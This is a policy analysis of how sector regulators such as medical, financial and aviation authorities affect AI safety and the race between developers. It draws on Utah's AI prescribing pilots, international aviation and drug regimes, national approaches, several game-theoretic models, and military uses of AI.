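Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI do a physician's work. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for that field agrees. Early agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool to help diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In autumn 2026, the state let Nolla Health's AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026)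 reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

Nolla's system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, and can prescribe only approved topical treatments. It must turn away or refer to a physician anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of review.

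| Stage | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions each week, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Physicians audit at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

To leave the first stage, the company must show that physicians agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and that, across hundreds of patients, the AI has not missed a single case its rules exclude. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), which draws on the company's announcement, reports that one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients.

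If something goes badly wrong, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, the company must be insured or able to cover claims itself, and patients keep their right to sue.

These tests should catch common mistakes but could miss rare ones. Suppose the AI treats a patient it should have turned away in one case in 200. The chance that this never happens in 300 cases is $0.995^{300}$, or about 22 percent. In the last stage, an audit of 10 percent of prescriptions would miss an isolated error nine times out of ten unless the patient complained. It is sensible to accept that uncertainty for acne cream, because most mistakes would do little lasting harm. Agreement with physicians also doesn't prove that the AI is right, because physicians are sometimes wrong.

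Utah's first prescribing pilot shows that a government can have medical experts available and still not consult them. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI from the company Doctronic would renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members are mostly physicians, learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In April its members wrote that each refill requires clinical judgement and asked the state to suspend the pilot.

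The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, a physician was still approving every renewal, and the board's role was only advisory. But the state offered the board a larger part in reviewing pilots. The board has since set up an AI working group that comments on new proposals.

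Early results were reassuring. Physicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board. The state later tightened the requirement for moving to lighter physician review, from 250 prescriptions completed by Doctronic in total to 250 in each group of medicines. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) still objects to the basic design, because human review becomes occasional as the AI gains independence.

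Under Utah's approach, a company that misses a benchmark cannot move to lighter review, however long it waits. Companies therefore gain more from being reliable than from being quick, which is an advantage for anyone worried about racing. But the reward goes to companies like Nolla and Doctronic, not necessarily to the developers of the most capable models.

### Competition above a safety floor

Companies might benefit from a rule that limits them. Suppose two companies each expect to earn $10 million from a diagnostic tool, and thorough tests cost $2 million. A company that skips the tests can start selling early and take $5 million in sales from a careful rival. However, each company that skips them costs both companies $2 million on average, because accidents make hospitals wary of all such tools. The table shows what one company earns.

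| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests thoroughly | $8 million | $1 million |
| Company skips the tests | $13 million | $6 million |

A company earns $5 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both companies skip them and each earns $6 million. If a regulator makes both companies test, each earns $8 million. The rule works only if the expected penalty for skipping the tests exceeds $5 million. A regulator that catches one violation in four would need a penalty of more than $20 million.

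The rule does not stop companies from hurrying, because whichever finishes its tests first can still start selling first. Drug companies pay to reach the market sooner. The FDA gives some companies a voucher that cuts the target time for reviewing a drug from ten months to six, and the holder may sell it. Buyers have often paid around $100 million for one, and in 2015 one company paid $350 million. Drug companies still race under some of the strictest safety rules in any industry, but the rules stop them from saving time by skipping trials.

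This limits how much a safety floor could achieve in AI. In Gan's model of three laboratories, much of the danger came from the reward for arriving early, which a floor leaves in place.

Aviation offers some evidence that minimum safety standards prevent a race to the bottom. For a 2020 study published by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley, Hunt interviewed experts from across the industry. He found limited evidence that competition was lowering safety standards for AI, and some evidence of a "long, slow" race to the top. Airlines and manufacturers also share information about failures through confidential reporting systems, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022). They have good reason to, since a crash scares passengers away from other airlines too. But Hunt did his study before language models became widespread, and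 the people he interviewed may have described their own industry too favorably.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest counterexample. Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted airlines to be able to buy it without paying for new simulator training. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) recounts that the company knowingly withheld information from regulators about a flaw in the aircraft's automatic flight controls. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, without the independent backup that aviation safety usually relies on.

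Safety floors may still be useful despite Boeing's conduct. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing lost far more than it could have saved on training. But the company tried to undercut the floor under competitive pressure, and it succeeded for a while because the regulator depended on it for information. AI regulators would depend on developers for information at least as much.

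### What rival countries will agree to

Nearly every country belongs to ICAO, including the United States, China and Russia. Its members adopt common standards for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. A country that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ. In return, countries generally accept each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet the minimum standards.

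ICAO audits its members but cannot fine them. Most of the pressure to comply comes from countries that control access to large markets. The FAA, for instance, checks whether other governments supervise their airlines properly. It downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. The European Union bans unsafe airlines from its airspace. A government that lowers its standards to help its airlines may therefore keep them out of the most profitable markets.

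Drug regulators have a similar arrangement. The United States, Europe and Japan began to align their requirements for drug trials in 1990, so that a company would not have to repeat studies for each. China joined in 2017. A separate forum of medical device regulators, which includes the American and Chinese agencies, published principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2025.

Rivals can agree on narrow rules, but narrowness alone did not make these agreements easy. Every country that wants its aircraft to land abroad gains from common standards, even if its rivals gain too, whereas a limit on AI training would require the leading countries to give up an advantage. The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, so even an agreement with obvious benefits for everyone took more than 25 years to include both superpowers.

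The Law of the Sea comes closest of Horowitz and Kahn's models to dealing with a strategic rivalry, and it has worked less well in handling such rivalry. China is a party to the convention but rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The United States accepts most of the rules but has never ratified the convention. Rival governments follow the parts of the convention that suit them, and would probably do the same with an AI agreement that affected their military position.

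ICAO's rules also apply only to civil aircraft. Governments may find it easy to agree on rules for AI in airliners and hospitals partly because those rules would not restrict the abilities they most want for themselves.

### National approaches

No major government relies purely on one kind of rule.

| Jurisdiction | Main approach | A weakness so far |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One AI law for all fields, with extra duties for risky uses and powerful general models | Some technical standards do not exist yet |
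| China | Separate rules for particular technologies | New technology can overtake a rule quickly |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, mostly through guidance | Few binding rules on general models |
| United States | Existing regulators, plus state laws | Unclear boundaries between state and federal powers |

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses and sets stricter requirements for others, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It also applies directly to developers of general models. If a developer trains a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes the model could pose a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it for dangerous weaknesses and report serious incidents. Even this law, which spans sectors, leaves some matters to sector regulators. Civil aviation, for example, remains largely under the EU's separate aviation law.

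An EU code of practice explains in detail how developers can meet their duties, but it binds only those who sign it. Schwab and colleagues found that no official European standard for general models existed by July 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 changed some details, including who receives certain incident reports.

China regulates particular technologies, an approach that is neither sector-specific nor fully horizontal. On 25 November 2022, it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for software that generates or alters images, sound and text. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules dealt mainly with problems such as labelling fake content, and China had new measures on generative AI in force by August 2023. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, uses this as an example of how quickly rules can become outdated. The example also shows that China can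 add rules quickly, since the 2023 measures took effect less than nine months after it issued the deep synthesis rules.

Britain asks existing regulators to apply their own powers to AI. Schwab and colleagues counted sixteen British documents on general-purpose AI. Only two were binding law, and both were sectoral. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it has no legal power to make a company submit a model or fix a problem.

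The United States also relies heavily on existing regulators, and in December 2025 President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The states have passed many AI laws, and Utah's pilots show how this mix of state and federal rules can leave responsibilities unclear. In ASCO AI in Oncology, the law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Utah office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's powers, but this does not settle whether the FDA should have reviewed Nolla's software.

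Schwab and colleagues provide the best count of how often governments use sector rules for general-purpose AI. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. By 30 July 2026, these jurisdictions had 101 relevant documents, 25 of them sectoral. Those 25 contained 97 of the 382 individual provisions. Ten jurisdictions had no sectoral documents.

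Financial services had the most sectoral provisions in the survey, with 21. Health had only eight, all from Singapore, and aviation had none. The survey covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so it leaves out the ordinary aviation and medical laws that also apply to AI. It also excludes military rules and does not cover the United States or China.

Financial regulators' informal documents carry unusual force. None of their 21 provisions in the survey was binding law, but 15 were guidance from a regulator with the power to enforce it. Only 14 percent of provisions across the whole survey were of this kind. Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to the relationship between a regulator and the companies it supervises. A bank that ignores its regulator's guidance can expect the regulator to raise the matter at the next inspection, so a financial regulator can act without waiting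 for a new law.

### Gaps, expertise, capture and relocation

Sector rules leave gaps where no regulator is responsible. South Korea has a general AI law with binding duties for developers, but its only provision for reporting serious AI incidents was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Even if every sector had complete rules, regulators could miss a problem that spans several sectors. If a flaw in one model led to a wrong dose in a hospital and a wrongly refused loan at a bank, each regulator would see one isolated mistake. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions that was responsible for combining such reports.

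Supporters of sector rules can reply that a central office could collect incident reports while each regulator kept its own powers. This answers the problem of scattered information well, but it makes the system partly horizontal. This arrangement also does little about hacking or biological weapons, which belong to no particular industry.

Expertise is uneven too. A medical board knows medicine but may know little about how AI fails, and a small agency may not be able to afford specialists. Utah asked the medical board, among others, to help assess about 40 new pilot proposals. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in AI governance. Only 31 were created for AI, and just four of those had enforcement powers, including one that existed only in a Kenyan bill.

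In many countries, sector regulators can enforce rules but may not understand AI, while the organisations with that expertise have no enforcement powers. Governments could have an AI institute test the general model once and share the results with the regulators of medicine, finance and aviation, who would then test each product in its own setting. Replacing the sector regulators with a single AI agency would help less, because the agency would also need to learn about medicine and aviation.

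Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. The FAA delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Some delegation is hard to avoid when the company has most of the experts, as AI developers do. Utah's medical board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The state denied having any interest in the companies' success, though one of its AI office's official aims is to encourage innovation.

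A single AI regulator could also be captured, and it would face some of the richest companies in the world. With many regulators, a developer would have to win over each one, but each might be easier to win over. Independent checks by foreign regulators help in either case. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Publishing the terms of each approval, as Utah does, lets outsiders notice when a regulator has asked for too little.

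Companies may also move to places with weaker rules. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Arizona, Delaware and Texas have programmes similar to Utah's. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version with waivers lasting up to ten years. If states relax their rules to attract companies, regulators could end up in their own race to the bottom.

Sector rules are fairly hard to escape by relocating, because they usually apply where a company sells its product, not where it has its offices. A manufacturer that moves abroad still needs American approval to sell to American hospitals. Relocation does work for services that people can reach online from anywhere, and for the training of general models, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another without involving any sector regulator.

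### From safer markets to less racing

Sector rules can reduce one kind of racing, in which companies in the same market compete by skipping safety work. Companies have much less reason to do this if every seller needs regulators' approval and the regulators can detect cheating. A global regime might achieve the same, but aviation and medicine already have working institutions, which governments can use without waiting for a treaty between the United States and China.

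The argument is much weaker for the race to build more capable models. Of the 97 sectoral provisions Schwab and colleagues found, 25 applied to companies that provide AI. Only four of those called for an evaluation of the general model, and none of the four was enforceable. Every enforceable sectoral provision applied to a system already in use at a supervised organisation. Governments could write stronger sector rules, but unlike a treaty on training runs, these would not limit how fast a developer trains its next model. They could affect that race only indirectly, through what regulated customers are willing to buy.

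## How a rule on users of AI affects the developers' race

A rule on hospitals or banks can restrain a frontier developer only if the developer changes how it builds models to keep those customers. It may do so, because regulated customers will avoid a model that makes compliance difficult, or it may leave the extra safety work to them. Researchers have modelled how companies divide this work along the supply chain and, separately, when rules help in a race.

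### A developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model a general developer and a specialist that adapts its model for one field, such as healthcare. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's performance and in its safety.
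3. The specialist sees the result and can improve both further.
4. The finished product earns revenue, which rises with performance and safety, and the two companies split it in fixed proportions.

Either company can also stay out, and then neither earns anything. "Safety" covers any spending that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or research into unsafe uses. Laufer and colleagues compare the general model to a base camp, from which the specialist climbs the rest of the way.

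The mechanism is easiest to see in a simpler game from the 2025 version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, in which the companies invest only in safety. Let $x$ be the safety level that the developer reaches, $y$ the level of the finished product and $\delta$ the developer's share of the revenue. The profits are

$$\text{developer: } \delta y - x^2, \qquad \text{specialist: } (1-\delta)y - (y-x)^2.$$

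The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The developer knows this and also invests up to 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. If a full unit of safety brings in $100 million, each company earns $18.75 million.

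### How a weak rule can lower safety

Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule lowers it to 0.4 because the developer can now invest nothing and rely on the specialist to raise safety from 0 to the required level. The developer then earns half of $40 million, or $20 million, up from $18.75 million. The specialist's profit drops to $4 million, but it stays in the market because leaving would earn it nothing.

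The developer could not have done this without the rule, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer's revenue would have fallen to $12.5 million. The rule makes it profitable for the developer to leave a gap because it forces the specialist to fill it.

The table applies the same formulas to several rules, still with an equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit ($ million) | Specialist's profit ($ million) |
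|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 41.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers safety. If the developer receives only a tenth of the revenue, it has less to gain from leaving a gap, and the range shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.5.

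A strict rule on the specialist raises safety, but the developer takes most of the benefit. When the specialist must reach a safety level of 1, the developer does just enough work to keep the specialist in business and more than doubles its profit. A rule on users could therefore leave a frontier developer with more money for its next model.

In the full game, where the companies also invest in performance, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety whenever both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. The proof assumes costs of the same squared form. Letting the companies bargain over how to share the revenue does not remove the effect. The effect never occurs if the rule covers only the developer, or if the minimum is above the level that the market would reach anyway.

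The effect may still be small in practice. When Laufer and colleagues simulated bargaining between the companies, only a narrow range of rules lowered safety, and only modestly. They present these results as possibilities within a model, not measurements of real laws. Regulators should still avoid setting a sector's safety minimum at or slightly below what good products already achieve, which may be tempting because companies rarely object to a standard they already meet.

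In one set of simulations in the 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues varied how much an investment in safety raised or lowered the cost of performance. When the rule covered only the specialist, the developer invested only in performance and left the specialist to bring the product up to the safety minimum. When the rule covered only the developer and the two goals interfered strongly with each other, the companies swapped roles. If real companies divide the work this way, a rule on hospitals could encourage a frontier developer to concentrate on the capability it is racing for. But the developer in these simulations has no rival, so they cannot show whether the race would speed up.

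### Rules for both companies

A rule that covers both the developer and the specialist can increase both companies' earnings. With safety minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and each company earns $25 million instead of $18.75 million.

The developer and the specialist could not reach this result with an informal promise. Once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75 and earn $31.25 million. That would leave the developer with $12.5 million, so it would not make the investment. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, separate from any race between developers. A binding rule lets each invest knowing that the other must invest too.

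Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. This explanation fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests, though both companies mostly talk about rules that would bind their rivals rather than their customers.

Sector regulators can usually set minimum standards only for products used in their sector. A health authority can set one for a diagnostic product, but setting one for the general model behind it normally requires a separate law on developers. Contracts might sometimes have the same effect as such a law. If hospitals had to obtain evidence of particular tests from their supplier, a developer that wanted their business would have to run those tests.

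Laufer and colleagues also assume that a specialist can only add safety. But fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a developer has built, as they acknowledge in a June 2025 revision. They also leave open what happens when specialists compete, when several general developers compete, or when each field has different rules, all of which a frontier developer faces.

### Customers who compete on safety

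*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines the first of these, competition among the downstream firms. In one example, several travel agencies use the same language model in their customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. The developer can reduce such errors by training the model on more safety data, and each agency can add its own training.

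The developer invests first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide how much safety training to add and finally compete for customers. The developer's data help everyone but are less relevant to any one agency's work. An agency's total safety investment is therefore

$$k + n^{\rho},$$

where $k$ is the amount of data it adds, $n$ is the amount the developer used, and $\rho$, which is less than 1, measures how well the developer's data carry over.

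Each agency has a target for this total and adds whatever the developer has not provided. Suppose the target is 250 and $\rho$ is 0.5. If the developer trains on 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 of the agency's own, and the agency adds 150. If the developer cuts back to 2,500 examples, they are worth only 50, so the agency adds 200.

In this model, a weak rule on the agencies cannot backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their simpler cost function and to the lack of a detailed model of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that Tsoy's agencies fill any gap the developer leaves even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the developer no new opportunity. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount unless a rule forces it to do more. Which model is closer to reality depends on what customers do when a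 developer cuts back on safety, which researchers could observe.

Competition gives the agencies an additional reason to invest, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. They tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. For example, if five agencies sell moderately similar products ($\gamma = 0.5$ on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and the costs of accidents fall in proportion to the data used, Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target about 50 percent above the level that would maximise combined profit. Adding competitors does not always improve safety, because it also reduces each agency's profit, which lowers the amount that each wants to invest.

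The developer, on the other hand, may invest too little in safety training, because it pays the full cost but can recover only part of the benefit through fees. The agencies would collectively gain by paying for more, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay. Having many customers encourages the developer to invest more, because one round of training helps all of them. With enough customers, the developer may do so much that they add nothing themselves.

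A stricter rule on the agencies raises total safety in Tsoy's model, but it often leaves the developer's behaviour unchanged. As long as the agencies do some of the safety training themselves, they do all the extra work that the rule requires. The developer does more only if its customers had left all the safety training to it and its model falls short of the new minimum. A sector rule would therefore have the most influence on a developer whose customers use its model with little or no change. Hospitals and small banks that lack AI specialists may well use models this way.

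It may matter little whether a regulator holds the developer or its customers liable for accidents. Tsoy calculates that if the law moves part of an existing liability from the customers to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and nobody changes how much they invest in safety. This would help sector regulators, who can usually fine only the customers. But real developers and customers may not negotiate so smoothly, especially when a small clinic buys access on standard terms.

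Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. The exclusion is the more serious limit for an argument about racing, since hospitals have little reason to pay for tests of dangerous abilities. Tsoy also finds that several competing developers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety, provided that customers cannot switch too easily. But these developers compete only for customers, and none of them gains an extra reward for being first.

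### When the prize is close

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study a race that does have such a prize and ask when regulating it would help. Developers need a certain number of rounds to reach supremacy in some field of AI. They earn a little from their products in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions. An unsafe one moves $s$ times as fast but has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

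The length of the race determines whether the prize or the income from products matters more. In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market for products is worth 4 per round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, far more than the income from products. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize averages only 0.01 per round and hardly matters.

In a short race, two unsafe developers finish $s$ times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability $1-p$. Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe when $(1-p)s < 1$, or

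$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Safety does not necessarily spread under that condition, because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one. Measured in prizes per unit of time, a safe developer earns ½ against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns $(1-p)s$ and $(1-p)s/2$ against the same two opponents. If a developer is equally likely to meet either, safety pays better only when

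$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance of a setback | Best for developers as a group | What spreads without a rule | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

With more than two developers, the middle range grows, because at least one of them is likely to be unsafe and win.

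In a long race, safe behaviour spreads more easily because no large prize rewards speed. Developers can even be too cautious. If setbacks are unlikely, they would gain as a group from moving faster, but they stay cautious, and stricter monitoring makes them more cautious still. In an article for The Conversation, Han and co-authors call short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons". They recommend regulating the sprints first and warn that a single rule for every race would work badly.

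Their advice supports different rules for different races, depending on how soon someone can win rather than which industry will use the product. Companies making AI tools for planning hospital staffing may be in a long race. If their tools run on a general model whose developer is in a short one, a rule suited to the hospital market may be far too mild for that developer.

Han and colleagues also include a simple form of regulation, in which an unsafe developer may be caught in any round and lose that round's income from its products. This resembles a sector regulator taking an unsafe product off the market. The chance of detection does not affect either threshold for the short race, because the lost sales are tiny compared with the prize. It has a strong effect in the long race, where penalties on product sales are least needed.

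The middle range of risk is probably wider in reality than these formulas imply, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average gains. They also consider setbacks that hurt rival developers, which do not change the thresholds for the short race. But they do not count harm to the public. If they did, requiring safety would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

### A sector rule in a two-team race

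Sector rules could matter more if regulated customers were a large part of the prize for winning the race. The example that follows illustrates this using the two-team race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it is not a published result. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model.

As before, a developer's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Enmity ($e$) runs from 0, when a developer does not care who wins, to 1, when it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and no rule, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without tempting the rival to overtake if enmity is 0.5, but only up to 0.2 if enmity is 1.

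Now suppose a quarter of the prize comes from regulated customers, who refuse to buy from a developer whose safety level is below 0.5. A winner below that level gets only three quarters of the prize.

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can now choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the rival would have to drop to just under 0.4 and lose the regulated customers, which makes overtaking worth about $0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. Letting the leader win is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the rival, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 40 percent, and no developer incurs the penalty, because the leader meets the customers' standard and keeps the whole prize.

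At an enmity of 1, the rule doesn't make anyone safer. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the rival could overtake it with a level just under 0.1. That would be worth only about 0.075 to the rival after the lost sales, but letting the leader win would be worth 0. The leader therefore has to stay at 0.2, and the chance of disaster remains 80 percent. The rule also costs the leader money because it loses the regulated customers.

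More generally, if an unsafe winner loses a fraction $f$ of the prize and the lead is $\Delta$, the highest safety level that the leader can choose is

$$\frac{(1-f)\Delta}{e-f}.$$

This holds when $e$ is greater than $f$ and the rival could not overtake while meeting the customers' standard. When $e = 1$, the fraction $f$ cancels out, leaving only $\Delta$, however large the lost sales are.

| Enmity | Highest safety level without the rule | With the rule | Change in the chance of disaster |
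|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 50% to 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 60% to 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 73% to 70% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% to 80% |

(At an enmity of 0.4, the limit is 0.7 because above that level the rival could overtake and still meet the standard of 0.5.)

Lost sales deter a developer from racing only if it fears its rival's victory less than it fears a disaster. Such a developer has a reason to hold back, since the rival may then win safely. If the rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster, any chance of winning is better than none, even if lost sales leave only a fraction of the reward. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that competitors for AGI who see coming second as infinitely bad will race however large the possible catastrophe is.

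Very large penalties can still influence a developer that is hostile but not completely so. At an enmity of 0.9, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.22 without a rule. To raise that to 0.4, unsafe developers would have to lose 80 percent of the prize. Medicine, finance and aviation are unlikely to make up that much of what a frontier developer hopes to win, particularly if it wants military or political power as well as revenue.

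The strictness of the standard matters too. At an enmity of 0.5, if the standard were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the leader could choose 0.5 at most, because above that the rival could overtake and still keep its regulated customers. A standard of 0.2 would have no effect, though in Laufer and colleagues' game a weak standard can do harm.

The rule must also affect the rival. If only the leader sells to the regulated customers, as might happen if American hospitals did not buy Chinese models, the rival loses nothing by being unsafe. The leader is then back to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5, falls short of the standard, and loses a quarter of its prize. An American sector rule can therefore do more to restrain competition among companies that seek American customers than competition with a foreign developer that doesn't seek them.

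Enmity is probably lower between two American companies than between the United States and China, which also suggests that sector rules are better suited to commercial races. But a company's managers may believe that a careless rival would cause a catastrophe, or that an authoritarian government would misuse its victory. In that case, their company could behave as recklessly as a hostile state.

The example generously treats safety as a single quality, so that whatever satisfies a hospital also prevents a disaster. But a developer could make its medical product very reliable and still skip tests for dangerous abilities. Lost sales would then push the developer to improve the product without slowing the race or making it safer.

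### Evidence from real markets

The car market offers some evidence on whether customers reward safety of their own accord. In 1956, Ford ran a safety campaign and offered seat belts for an extra $9. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that the campaign gave Ford no competitive advantage.

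Ford's experience suggests that a developer cannot count on customers to pay for safety voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about regulated customers such as banks, which cannot simply ignore their supervisor the way a driver in 1956 could choose a car without seat belts. The effect on AI developers depends on whether a supervisor's demands on banks also influence the company that trains the model.

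When a new sector rule takes effect, researchers could test whether it influences developers by comparing those with different exposure to that sector. If a new rule on banks influences developers, those that sell a lot to banks should change their safety work more than those that sell little. Comparing countries would be harder, because developers sell much the same model everywhere. The study would need developers' revenue by industry, which would also show roughly how large the fraction $f$ in the two-team example could be.

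Contracts and product changes could help researchers decide between Laufer and colleagues' model and Tsoy's by showing whether customers add their own safeguards when a developer weakens or removes one. If customers do so even in unregulated fields, Tsoy's account is more plausible, and weak sector rules are probably harmless. If only regulated customers do so, developers could shift safety work to them. Researchers should then check whether developers spend less on safety after a sector rule takes effect.

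Researchers would also need to check which kind of safety improves. A developer might respond to a rule on banks by keeping better records and making a special version of its product for them. Those changes could protect the banks' customers without affecting the race. More thorough testing of the general model before release, including tests for abilities that don't matter to banks, would be evidence of a wider effect.

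None of these comparisons would show how developers behave when they fear a rival will win, because they might take precautions in quiet periods and drop them in a close race. The most informative cases would be those where a developer had to choose between meeting regulated customers' requirements and releasing a model before a rival. If developers repeatedly accepted the delay, that would be good evidence that sector rules can restrain a race. If they released the model on time and let regulated customers wait, the rules would protect those customers but not restrain the race.

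## Military use of AI as a regulated sector

Armed forces buy AI, as hospitals and banks do, but no outside regulator can block a product they want. A defence ministry orders a weapon, decides how safe it must be, runs the tests and usually keeps the results secret. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires its members to check whether each new weapon would break the laws of war, but each government does this check itself and need not publish the result.

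Independent testers inside a ministry also have limited power because the ministry can cut their staff, whereas a drug company cannot dismiss the FDA's reviewers. The Pentagon's testing office reports to the defence secretary, and in May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number.

AI development most resembles an arms race in the military, where each side is under pressure to automate its decisions as fast as the other. Any rule that binds both sides has to come from an agreement between them.

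### Weapons, targeting and nuclear command

Diplomats and campaigners want to limit three military uses of AI, in which people have very different roles.

| Use | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Finds, chooses and attacks a target | Decide where and when to send the weapon |
| Targeting support | Suggests what to strike | Approve or reject the suggestions |
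| Nuclear command | Helps to detect an attack, advise leaders or pass on orders | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons |

A soldier might send an autonomous drone to attack tanks in an area without knowing which tank it will hit. The draft definition in the UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. For decades, navies have used guns that fit this description to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to aim at.

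Targeting software appears to fall outside that definition because an officer approves the attack. But an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds may exercise no more judgement than the soldier who launched the drone. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore lead armies to add hurried human approval to an otherwise automatic process.

The greatest fear in nuclear command is a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system signaled the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A rule requiring a person to decide whether to launch would keep someone in Petrov's position, but a government could still use AI to produce the warnings that person relies on.

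### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

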